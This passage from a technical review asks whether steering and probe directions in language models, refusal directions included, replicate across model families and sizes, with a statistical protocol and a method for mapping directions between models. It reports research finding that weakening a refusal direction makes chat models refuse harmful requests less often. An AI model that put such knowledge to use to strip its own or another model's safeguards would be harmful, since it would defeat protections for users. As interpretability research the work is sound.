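| Rotated | (2.6, 1.8) | (0.6, 0.8), copied from the original | −1 | −1 |

The copied direction does nothing, although the rotated model has an equally effective direction elsewhere.

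*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns can widen a model without changing its function. If a model uses only $N$ of its $M$ dimensions, a random unit vector has on average only $N/M$ of its squared length in those dimensions. Random directions of equal norm could therefore be weaker controls in wider models, which is another reason to match them by side effect.

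*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that some coordinates of trained models have special significance. It tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's updates separately. But this doesn't mean that the coordinates of two separately trained models correspond.

### Three claims about generalisation

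"The finding generalises to other models" can mean any of these:

- Re-extraction works: the same search procedure finds a causally active subspace in each model.
- The effect has a similar size in each model.
- A direction found in one model also works in another.

In the rotated toy model, re-extracting the direction works and the effect has exactly the same size, but the copied direction fails. The copied direction would work if it were first multiplied by $R$. A transfer test therefore needs a map between the two spaces, and its result depends on how well the experimenter fits that map. Conversely, a direction might transfer but have only a tenth of its original effect.

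The lack of a significant difference between two models' effects isn't evidence that the effects are similar in size. Suppose the average effect is 1.0 in one model, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.2, and 1.3 in another, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.1. The difference isn't significant, but the second effect could plausibly be half or twice the first. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference still counts as similar, and then check whether the interval for the difference or ratio lies within that range. The comparison also depends on the unit used to measure the effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of trained directions grew with model size even when expressed as multiples of the total effect, so a trend across model sizes could come from the training objective.

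### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Once entry-by-entry comparison is ruled out, researchers need another way to decide whether two models have "the same" mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes of correspondence, using attention heads as the main example. All five can also apply to a subspace:

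| Axis | Claim about two models | Test for a subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job | Repeat the search, intervene, and check that the stated output moves as predicted and by more than with control directions |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Repeat the search at saved checkpoints and record when the effect first passes the threshold |
| Positional | They occupy similar absolute or relative positions | Record the relative depth and token position with the largest effect |
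| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways | Freeze or patch later components to find out which ones carry the effect |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometric arrangement | Compare the rank, the shape and the angles between several concepts' directions within each model |

Trott considers function the only axis on which two mechanisms must match to count as doing the same thing. Comparing them on the other axes makes the claim more informative, and a mismatch there can itself be a finding. On the configurational axis, the only useful quantities are those that rotation doesn't change, such as the angle between a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. The entries of either vector change under rotation, so they aren't useful for this comparison.

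Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on attention heads that attend from each token to the one just before it. The test used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 16 checkpoints per model. Trott ran each checkpoint on ten English stories of about 1,000 words, averaged the share of attention that each head gave to the previous token, and recorded the highest average among the model's heads.

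The timing was very consistent. Strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens, and a single smooth curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The training curves of two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 across sizes. The layer position of the previous-token heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes they showed only some tendency towards the middle layers.

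These correlations overstate how precisely the timing matches. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, and the early checkpoints are about a factor of two apart, so small differences would be hard to detect. The larger models did start slightly earlier. All the models trained on the same text, so the result is little evidence about timing in other families. More basically, as Trott acknowledges, the study measured where heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the output.

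Rivière and Trott (2025) came closer to a causal test in *Start Making Sense(s)*. They looked for heads that help Pythia distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Disabling these heads impaired this ability, particularly in the 14-million-parameter model. When they repeated their training analysis with that model's other seeds, the timing was again similar, but the layer containing the key heads varied. A replication that checked only the original layer could therefore have missed the mechanism in a model with the same design.

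Subspaces may be more stable than individual components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the algorithm for indirect object identification stayed the same across training and model sizes even when the heads carrying it out changed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar finding that individual features were unstable across independently trained sparse autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. They conclude that researchers looking for what stays constant may have to change what they study along the way. The autoencoder result doesn't show whether separately trained language models share a subspace, because it only concerns separately trained autoencoders.

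### A protocol

1. State which of the three claims the study tests and which models it should cover, such as chat models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.
2. Choose several families, at least two sizes in each, and several seeds of one design where they exist. Include base and chat versions if the claim covers both.
3. Set one family aside and don't run the search on it yet.
4. List the candidate sites by relative depth and token position, with the same number of candidates in every model.
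5. Use the remaining families to settle the search procedure, the strength rule and the success threshold, then write them down. From this point they don't change.
6. Check that each model can do the task, using a minimum accuracy also fixed in advance.
7. Run the full procedure on every model, including the family set aside, and report every result.

A complete rule for step 5 might specify a mean difference from 500 matched pairs, with the layer chosen on separate validation pairs and the strength set to give a KL divergence of 0.01 on one bank of neutral texts. The procedure would succeed in a model if the effect on new inputs had a 95% interval above zero, exceeded the 97.5th percentile of 1,000 random directions scaled to the same KL divergence, and had the wrong sign on at most 20% of inputs. These numbers are only examples, but without such a rule researchers can easily adjust the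 strength or layer for each disappointing model until it passes. KL divergence isn't perfectly comparable between model families, which split the same text into different tokens, so it helps to report the strength in units of the mean difference between the classes as well.

**Matching layers.** If a layer $\ell_A$ out of $L_A$ worked in the first model, its counterpart in a model with $L_B$ layers is roughly

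$$\ell_B \approx \ell_A\,\frac{L_B}{L_A}.$$

Wolfram and Schein (2025) give evidence for this rule from 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. For each layer, they found the ten nearest neighbours of every text in a sample of 2,048, then counted how many of these two layers shared. Layers at similar relative depths in different models shared more neighbours than other pairs of layers, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. *Towards Universality* (2024) found a similar pattern between Pythia and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. A feature in layer $\ell$ of a 12-layer Pythia usually matched one near layer $2\ell$ of a 24-layer Mamba.

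Matching layers by proportional depth is only approximate. In one of Wolfram and Schein's examples, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of a text's ten neighbours. These models have 32 and 42 layers, so proportional scaling would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Raj's most effective steering layers were also much deeper in Qwen2.5 than in Mistral and Llama. Testing a range of depths is therefore safer, say ten layers spread evenly from 20% to 80% of the way through each model. Using the same number of layers in every model keeps deeper models from getting more chances to succeed.

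**Choosing varied models.** Attention design is worth varying. In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that intervening on the most influential single head flipped 43% to 63% of answers in multi-head models but 20% in grouped-query models. It also compared models' states using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1, which was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. From this it predicts that findings about early processing should carry over between architectures and findings about late layers mostly won't. The score compares the geometry of states and doesn't measure the effects of interventions, so a replication needs both early and late sites to test the prediction.

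Holding out an entire model family is a stronger test than holding out another size from a family already used to develop the procedure. Choices tuned on Qwen at 7 billion parameters may also suit Qwen at 14 billion because the two share data and training methods. If the experimenter changes the procedure in response to results from the held-out family, the revised procedure needs to be tested on a new one.

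**Reporting failures.** A replication can fail for several reasons. The model may be unable to do the task. Whole-state patching may have no effect at any candidate site, which would suggest that the sites are wrong. Or whole-state patching may work while the search finds no direction that beats its controls, which is the most direct evidence against re-extraction. The report should give the number of models in each group, including those excluded in step 6, because a success rate means little unless the reader knows how many models the experimenter tried.

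### How many models are enough

For claims about models in general, the sample size is the number of models. Testing more inputs makes the estimate for each model more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

If the procedure succeeds in a share $p$ of all models in the population, the chance that it succeeds in all $n$ independently drawn models is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

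$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For three models, this bound is $0.05^{1/3} = 0.37$, so three successes out of three are still compatible with a procedure that fails in most models. The last column gives the bound if one model fails.

| Models tested | Lower bound if all succeed | Lower bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 13 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
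| 29 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The rate $p$ describes the whole procedure, including how often it detects a real effect. If every model had the subspace but the test detected it only 90% of the time, all 13 models would pass in about one study out of four. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the subspace.

These bounds assume independent draws, which siblings from one family are not. They share data, design and training recipe, so if the search works in one of them it will probably work in the next. A common approximation replaces $n$ with an effective number of models,

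$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of models per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between siblings' outcomes. With 12 successes from three families of four models each, the lower bound is 0.78 if $\rho$ is 0, about 0.54 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 0.37 if $\rho$ is 1. When every model succeeds, the data give no estimate of $\rho$, because there is no variation between families. The cautious choice is to report the bound for the number of families alongside the bound for the number of models.

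Separate families aren't fully independent either. Many train on overlapping web text, and one developer may build on another's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) points out that comparing weights directly can miss this reuse if the developer has also rotated the copied weights. Trott adds that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models. The bounds therefore apply, at best, to models much like those tested.

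The same reasoning applies to the size of the effect. Suppose the average effects in three models are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, each known to within 0.1, giving a mean of 0.8. An interval that covers only variation between inputs runs from about 0.74 to 0.86 and applies only to these three models. A standard 95% interval that treats the models as the sample runs from −0.3 to 1.9, so the average effect across all such models could be zero.

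In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times from different seeds and developed a method for testing whether a finding holds for the training procedure or only for one trained model, such as the original BERT. The original scored higher than all 25 new runs on one benchmark and lower than all of them on another, although small differences in training may also have contributed. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples both seeds and test inputs. When it compares models with and without an intervention, it keeps each seed's two results paired. The method can be adapted to model families by resampling whole families instead of seeds, but three families give only ten distinct resamples, so the interval will be crude.

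### Running the original code

Before repeating a published search in new models, it's worth checking that the original code reproduces the original result, because otherwise a failure in a new model could come from a bug. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that runs a project's code and compares the results with the written report. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI research agents and ten by humans. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. One human-written repository was missing the code for two of the reported analyses, and another had an invalid notebook file that wouldn't open.

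The 90% figure needs some care because a project passed an item only if it passed in all three of the agent's runs, and the checklist also penalised needlessly repeated code. The agent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they missed. When it couldn't run code, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The agent took under an hour or so per project, compared with an average of 2.2 hours for the experts, so the check is quick enough to do routinely.

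MechEvalAgent also tests whether a finding holds in a new model, but these tests are less convincing. In some cases, it checked only whether the general function of the early layers carried over, which the experts considered insufficient. It is therefore more useful for verifying the starting point of a replication than for replacing the replication.

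## Results when the search is repeated across families and sizes

Researchers who repeat a search in a second model usually find a working direction in it too. There is much less evidence that the effect is similar in size, partly because few studies measure it on a scale that can be compared across models.

### Gender directions, an early comparison

Fabien Roger, at SaferAI, made one of the early comparisons. He had developed Causal Direction Extraction, which uses interventions to find the direction with the most information about a concept, and tried it on gender in GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model. He then compared several kinds of gender direction across models of different sizes, at matched relative depths, and saw no clear trend. The mean difference was close to the direction from RLACE, the trained erasure method, and took far less computation to find. The difference between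 the output vectors of "she" and "he" seemed to work slightly better in small models. In larger ones, the most effective direction sometimes changed abruptly from one stretch of layers to the next.

These results were too noisy to settle much. The benchmarks were small, and Roger's RLACE results varied from run to run. He considered the data too weak to tell whether the GPT-J direction mostly captured gender. If repeating a search in one model changes the result, a difference between two models may come from the same variation between runs. An experimenter therefore needs several runs per model before comparing models.

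Results can also vary with the choice of labelled texts. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extract gender vectors with a probability weighting that needs no labelled data, which removes one choice that could differ between replications.

### Refusal in several families

Refusal is probably the behaviour for which the search has been repeated most often. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) extracted the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests from 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, strengthening this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made the model refuse harmful ones less often. Thirteen successes in 13 models give a lower bound of 0.79 on the success rate, but the models belong to only five families, and counting each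 family once lowers the bound to 0.55.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction with more kinds of refusal. They computed 11 directions in each of three chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B), using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that didn't for each direction. The refusal categories included hate speech, crime, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma, the cosines between the directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

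These cosines are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the mean states $a$ and $b$ for two kinds of refusal and the mean state $c$ for the benign prompts are perpendicular and equally long. The directions $a - c$ and $b - c$ then have a cosine of 0.5, even though the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is 0. Much of the similarity could therefore come from the shared benign prompts.

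Joad and colleagues also steered along each direction. They tested 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. One direction, from the incomplete requests, behaved differently from the rest:

| Model | Incomplete requests: harmful refused | Incomplete requests: benign refused | Other ten directions: harmful refused | Other ten directions: benign refused |
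|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94% | 96–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 70% | 88–100% | 85–100% |
| Qwen-7B | 50% | 47% | 93–97% | 90–100% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one shared control for refusal and differ mainly in how they make the model word its answer. For example, a direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human. The table is weak evidence for a shared control, because directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike whatever they represent. The results at lower strengths are better evidence, since refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together there too. In Qwen, however, the direction from incomplete requests had no effect even at the reported strength. Removal also had less uniform effects than steering, as some refusals of incomplete or impossible requests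 remained after Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of refusal its own controls, which avoids the problem with shared benign prompts. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and wording. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and another for the number of a real private person, which it shouldn't give out. Each has a control that changes only the target, so the model can answer. They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each as released and after the same additional refusal training.

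| Model | Highest cosine between the two directions | Accuracy of safety probe on knowledge refusals | Accuracy of knowledge probe on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3-8B, retrained | 0.745 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.711 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma-2-9B, retrained | 0.699 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

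The two directions overlap substantially in every model, although taking the highest cosine across all layers makes the overlap look slightly larger than it would at a layer fixed in advance. Son and colleagues also report that each unit direction has a projection of length 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction common to both. This restates the cosine result, because two unit vectors with cosine $c$ always have projections of length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ onto the line halfway between them.

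A probe trained on safety refusals recognises them with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.86, and it recognises knowledge refusals about as well. A probe trained on knowledge refusals recognises safety refusals only a little better than guessing. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, with the order of the refusal training reversed, and on a second set of prompts. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on a shared refusal component. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge probe learned to recognise made-up names, which distinguish knowledge refusals from their controls but don't occur in the safety prompts.

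Some of the agreement between models comes from how Son and colleagues selected the prompts. They kept a set of four only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls, so the results describe clear cases that all the models handle the same way. Steering had less uniform effects. Adding either direction generally made the retrained models refuse more control prompts, but the increase was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma.

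Both studies used Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so their results are not fully independent. Their main models all have between seven and nine billion parameters, so the two studies don't show how the effect changes with size. Together with the results from the 13 earlier models, they make it likely that a search for a refusal direction will succeed in another chat model of this kind. They also make it doubtful that one direction describes every kind of refusal.

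### Predicting which concepts can be steered

Refusal is a single behaviour, and a model may be easy to steer on one concept but not on another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests whether a cheap measurement can predict the difference. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output vectors to the state at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. If $W_U$ is the matrix of output vectors and $t^*$ the correct next token, the measure for layer $\ell$ is

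$$A(\ell) = P\Big(\arg\max_t \big[W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big]_t = t^*\Big),$$

the share of prompts on which the correct token already ranks first. No training is necessary, and one forward pass per prompt covers every layer.

The study used 25 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and even or odd. For each concept, it computed the mean difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other, added it at each layer in turn, and recorded the largest rise in the probability of the target answer. The table gives the rank correlation across concepts between this rise and the highest value of $A$ at any layer, with the number of concepts in brackets.

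| Model | All concepts | Concepts with a peak $A$ above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The five models come from four families. The study set its cut-offs on the first three models and checked them on the last two, so Llama is roughly a held-out family, and the prediction worked there.

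The correlations in the first column are partly due to concepts for which $A$ and the effect are both close to zero. Without them, the correlation stays high in the Qwen and Llama models but drops to about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma, where so few concepts remain that the true correlation could easily be zero. The measure is therefore better established for ruling out concepts that won't steer than for ranking those that will. The correlation also depended on using standardised concepts, and was only 0.18 across a more varied set of tasks with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers.

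A relation is expected because steering adds a vector whose effect on the output depends on which tokens that vector favours. Odd and even numbers are an exception. In Gemma, the concept had a peak $A$ of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The mean difference didn't point towards the word "odd", which ranked below 13,000 other tokens when the study applied the output vectors to that direction.

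The ranking of concepts carried over between models. Values of $A$ from Gemma-2-2B predicted the steering effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, nearly as well as those models' own values did. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. An experimenter could therefore screen concepts on a small model first.

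### The best layer, and probes that succeed too early

In the four transformers where the study traced $A$ through the layers, it was zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the depth and then rose sharply. Steering prompts about London towards "Paris" likewise had no effect at the middle layer in either Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B, but changed the answers at a later layer with a higher $A$.

Since both quantities rise with depth, some of their agreement could reflect how close a layer is to the output. Adjusting for depth in Gemma reduced the pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51, though these are different kinds of correlation and not strictly comparable. The evidence that $A$ identifies the best layer is also less consistent than the summary suggests. For questions about capitals, continents and languages, the chosen layer achieves 100% of the best available effect in one table and 0.1% in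 another.

The preference for late layers probably applies to single-word factual answers and not to steering in general, since Raj found strong effects well before the last layers, as did Sadeghi and Becker.

Probe accuracy was an unreliable guide to where steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, logistic probes classified the prompts of five tasks with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. On the sequence task, which asks for the next month or weekday, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. On arithmetic, the probe's layer did nearly as well as the best one (0.113 compared with 0.130).

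The 93% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The study seems to have trained the probes to separate prompts whose answer was the steering target from all the others. Only ten of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so a probe that always predicted "other" would be right 98% of the time. Across the five tasks, this baseline ranges from 88% to 99%. An AUROC would show whether the early layers distinguished the answers. The steering result doesn't depend on the probes' accuracy, but it tested the mean difference, not the probes' directions.

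### Growth within the Pythia suite

To isolate the effect of size, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measured 23 concepts in five Pythia models:

| Parameters | Mean peak $A$ | Concepts with peak $A$ above 0.1 | Mean steering effect | Correlation between $A$ and the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
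| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 | 0.86 |

The study describes this as growth in the number of steerable concepts, from five to nine, followed by a plateau. But it counts a concept as steerable if $A$ exceeds 0.1, so the count is based on the predictor, not on the results of steering. The mean measured effect more than tripled between the two smallest models, fell at one billion parameters, and was no higher at 6.9 billion than at 410 million. The study's reported 3.4-fold increase compares only the smallest and largest models, so it leaves out the changes in between.

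Even the growth in $A$ may only reflect that larger models know more answers. In Gemma-2-2B, $A$ at the best layer was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly and between 0 and 0.17 on those it got wrong. Average $A$ would therefore rise with the share of correct answers even if models of every size represented each known answer in the same way. Restricting the comparison to prompts that all five models answer correctly would separate this effect from a change in representation. The table also has only one training run per size, so it doesn't measure variation between seeds.

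Other evidence on size is no clearer. The audit of 17 models detected no trend with size once it put steering strengths on a common scale. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured growth in DAS effects with size, but that growth depends on the training objective.

### Does the number of causal dimensions stay constant?

Sarkar and Deka make the stronger claim that a layer's causal dimensionality, the effective rank of its averaged Jacobian, doesn't grow with model size. If this were true, a layer in a large model would have no more causally active dimensions to find than a layer in a small one.

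For their indirect estimate, they took sparse autoencoders of seven widths (a width is the number of features) for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and gave each feature an attribution score. They set a threshold at the score that the top 2% of features exceeded in the smallest autoencoder, kept it fixed, and counted the features above it in the others:

| Autoencoder width | Features above the threshold |
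|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

To the last four widths $m$ they fitted the curve

$$N(m) = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-m/\tau}),$$

which levels off at $\kappa$. The result was $\kappa \approx 1{,}990$, or 86% of the state's 2,304 dimensions.

The data don't support an estimate this precise. The fit has two parameters and only four points, and the bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, so its upper end is more than twice the largest possible value. The last doubling of the width still raised the count by 87%, so the counts don't visibly level off. The ratio of 0.86 is the same estimate divided by 2,304, so it is equally uncertain, although Sarkar and Deka describe it as the robust finding and the absolute number as an order of magnitude.

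It is also unclear whether the method counts dimensions of the language model. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a random one, the count rose from 328 to 3,040, although the language model hadn't changed. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, none of their 24 trained autoencoders recovered any of them. The count also depends on the threshold. With the threshold at a tenth of the chosen value, the number of features above it grew 21-fold between the narrowest and widest autoencoders, while the number of features that were active at all grew 15.6-fold. The results failed a preregistered check that required growth below tenfold at four of five thresholds.

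The comparison between sizes used a single autoencoder width. At 16,384 features, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B both had exactly 328 features above the threshold. But for this comparison Sarkar and Deka set a separate threshold for each model, again at the top 2%, and

$$0.02 \times 16{,}384 = 327.68.$$

Any model would give a count of 328, even one with random scores. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge this but still list the equal counts as confirmation that the dimensionality is constant. Their counts across families, 2,622 such features for Llama-3.1-8B and 1,311 for Pythia-410M, are likewise fixed at 2% of the width of each model's autoencoder. Those autoencoders described MLP outputs instead of the residual stream.

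When Sarkar and Deka applied the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model's scores, 336 features exceeded it, only 2.4% more than with the 2B model's own threshold. When they varied the threshold from a tenth to ten times its original value, the ratio of the two models' counts stayed between 0.95 and 1.00. Neither result follows from the cut. They also found that about 98% of active features lie below the threshold in both models, but this mostly follows from the cut because nearly all features are active.

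The first two results are reasonable evidence that attribution scores have a similar distribution in the two models, at one layer of each. They don't determine the number of independent directions, since both autoencoders have 16,384 features while the states have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions. The counts are compatible with the larger model having a causal dimensionality of 1,990, like the smaller one, which would be 56% of its dimensions. They are also compatible with about 3,080, which would be 86%, the fraction the smaller model supposedly uses. An experimenter could distinguish these by estimating the averaged Jacobian directly in both models from random vectors and backward passes. This would take several thousand passes per model, because an average of $n$ such samples has rank at most $n$.

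### Beyond transformers

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a recurrent state of fixed size, which each new token updates, so they can show whether a finding depends on attention. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They disabled selected activations in each model and measured how well it completed sentences about nine kinds of fact. Their output measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of the correct answer, so higher values mean worse predictions. Four of the nine show the range of results:

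| Kind of fact | GPT-2 Small, before and after | Mamba-130M, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 121 → 79 | 40 → 231 |
| Original network | 77 → 74 | 45 → 220 |
| Continent | 66 → 36 | 35 → 51 |
| Country of origin | 139 → 169 | 126 → 287 |

In Mamba, perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact, by 46% to 475%, with a median of 128%. Mohan and colleagues report a 394% increase as the overall result, but that figure matches only one kind of fact, "original network". In GPT-2, perplexity fell for seven kinds and rose by about 20% for the other two.

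Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba stores facts in relatively few overlapping subspaces, but they don't use "subspace" in the usual sense. They compute a weighted sum of the hidden states at all token positions, which gives a vector with 768 entries, and appear to treat each entry as a subspace. Their procedure selected 668 of these entries (87%), which is most of the vector. It ranked entries by how much they varied with Mamba's step size, a parameter that controls how strongly new input updates the recurrent state. GPT-2 has no such parameter, so the search can't have been the same in both models. The training data differed too. Comparing the two models therefore gives poor evidence about the effect of architecture.

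A control within Mamba is more informative. Mohan and colleagues multiplied the selected activations at layer 20 by a constant and measured 72.5% accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark, the same as without steering. Scaling randomly chosen activations at that layer lowered accuracy to 67%, and scaling those with the highest variance lowered it to 33.5%. Scaling the selected activations therefore did less harm than scaling the others, but it did not improve accuracy in this test. Elsewhere, Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5% gain on the same benchmark and an average gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models, some of which are modified versions of Mamba.

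The logit-lens pattern seems to depend less on architecture. In Mamba-1.4B and in RWKV-1.6B, another recurrent model, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* again found that $A$ stayed at zero through most of the layers and then rose sharply, usually to about the model's own accuracy on the task. The study didn't steer either model, so whether $A$ also predicts steering in them remains untested.

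## Transferring directions between models with fitted maps

Repeating a search in each model can show that they all have a refusal direction, for example, but not that these directions correspond to each other. A transfer test checks for this correspondence by converting a direction from one model (the source) into the coordinates of another (the target) and measuring its effect there. The conversion requires a map between the two residual streams because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates.

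### Fitting the map

Sadeghi and Becker give a clear version of the procedure in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They run both models on the same neutral text, which has nothing to do with the concept, and record a pair of states for each text. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so they use only the last token of each text, where both models have processed the same words. They then fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) by ridge regression:

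$$\min_{M,\,b}\ \sum_x \|h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\|^2 + \alpha\|M\|_F^2.$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' states and $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the fit stable when the states have thousands of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the map on 12,800 Wikipedia texts and used another 3,200 to choose $\alpha$. They fitted a second map from B to A in the same way.

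Next, they map the source's direction into the target, scale it to unit length and use it there. They compare it with the target's own direction for the same concept when both have the same side effect on neutral text. For steering, the score is the transferred direction's effect divided by that of the target's own direction. For a probe, it is the same ratio using AUROC minus 0.5, so a transferred probe that performs at chance scores 0. In both cases, a score of 1 means the transferred direction works as well as the target's own.

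### Why probes and steering vectors need different maps

A steering vector is a displacement. If steering moves the source's state from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the corresponding state in the target moves by

$$M_{A\to B}(h_A + \delta) + b - (M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so a steering direction goes through the forward matrix alone.

A probe assigns a score to a state. To use A's probe $w$ in B, the experimenter has to convert B's state back into A's coordinates and score it there:

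$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b') = (M_{B\to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The probe's direction in B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to $w$. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use the same two rules in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

Suppose the map from A to B doubles the first entry of the state and halves the second. The reverse map halves the first and doubles the second. The vector $(1, 1)$ then becomes $(2, 0.5)$ as a steering direction and $(0.5, 2)$ as a probe. The cosine between them is $2/4.25 = 0.47$, an angle of 62 degrees. Scoring two states shows what happens if the experimenter uses the wrong one as a probe:

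| State in A | Same state in B | Score in A with (1, 1) | Score in B with (0.5, 2) | Score in B with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 4) | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The probe law reproduces both scores exactly. The steering law reverses their order, so a probe transferred that way could perform worse than guessing.

If the map is a pure rotation, its transpose is its inverse, so the two laws give the same vector. Fitted maps between real models stretch some directions more than others, and the forward and reverse maps aren't exact inverses even when the models have the same width. In one dimension without a penalty, for example, the product of the forward and reverse slopes is the share of variance the fit explains, whereas exact inverses would have a product of 1.

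### Transfer without a fitted map

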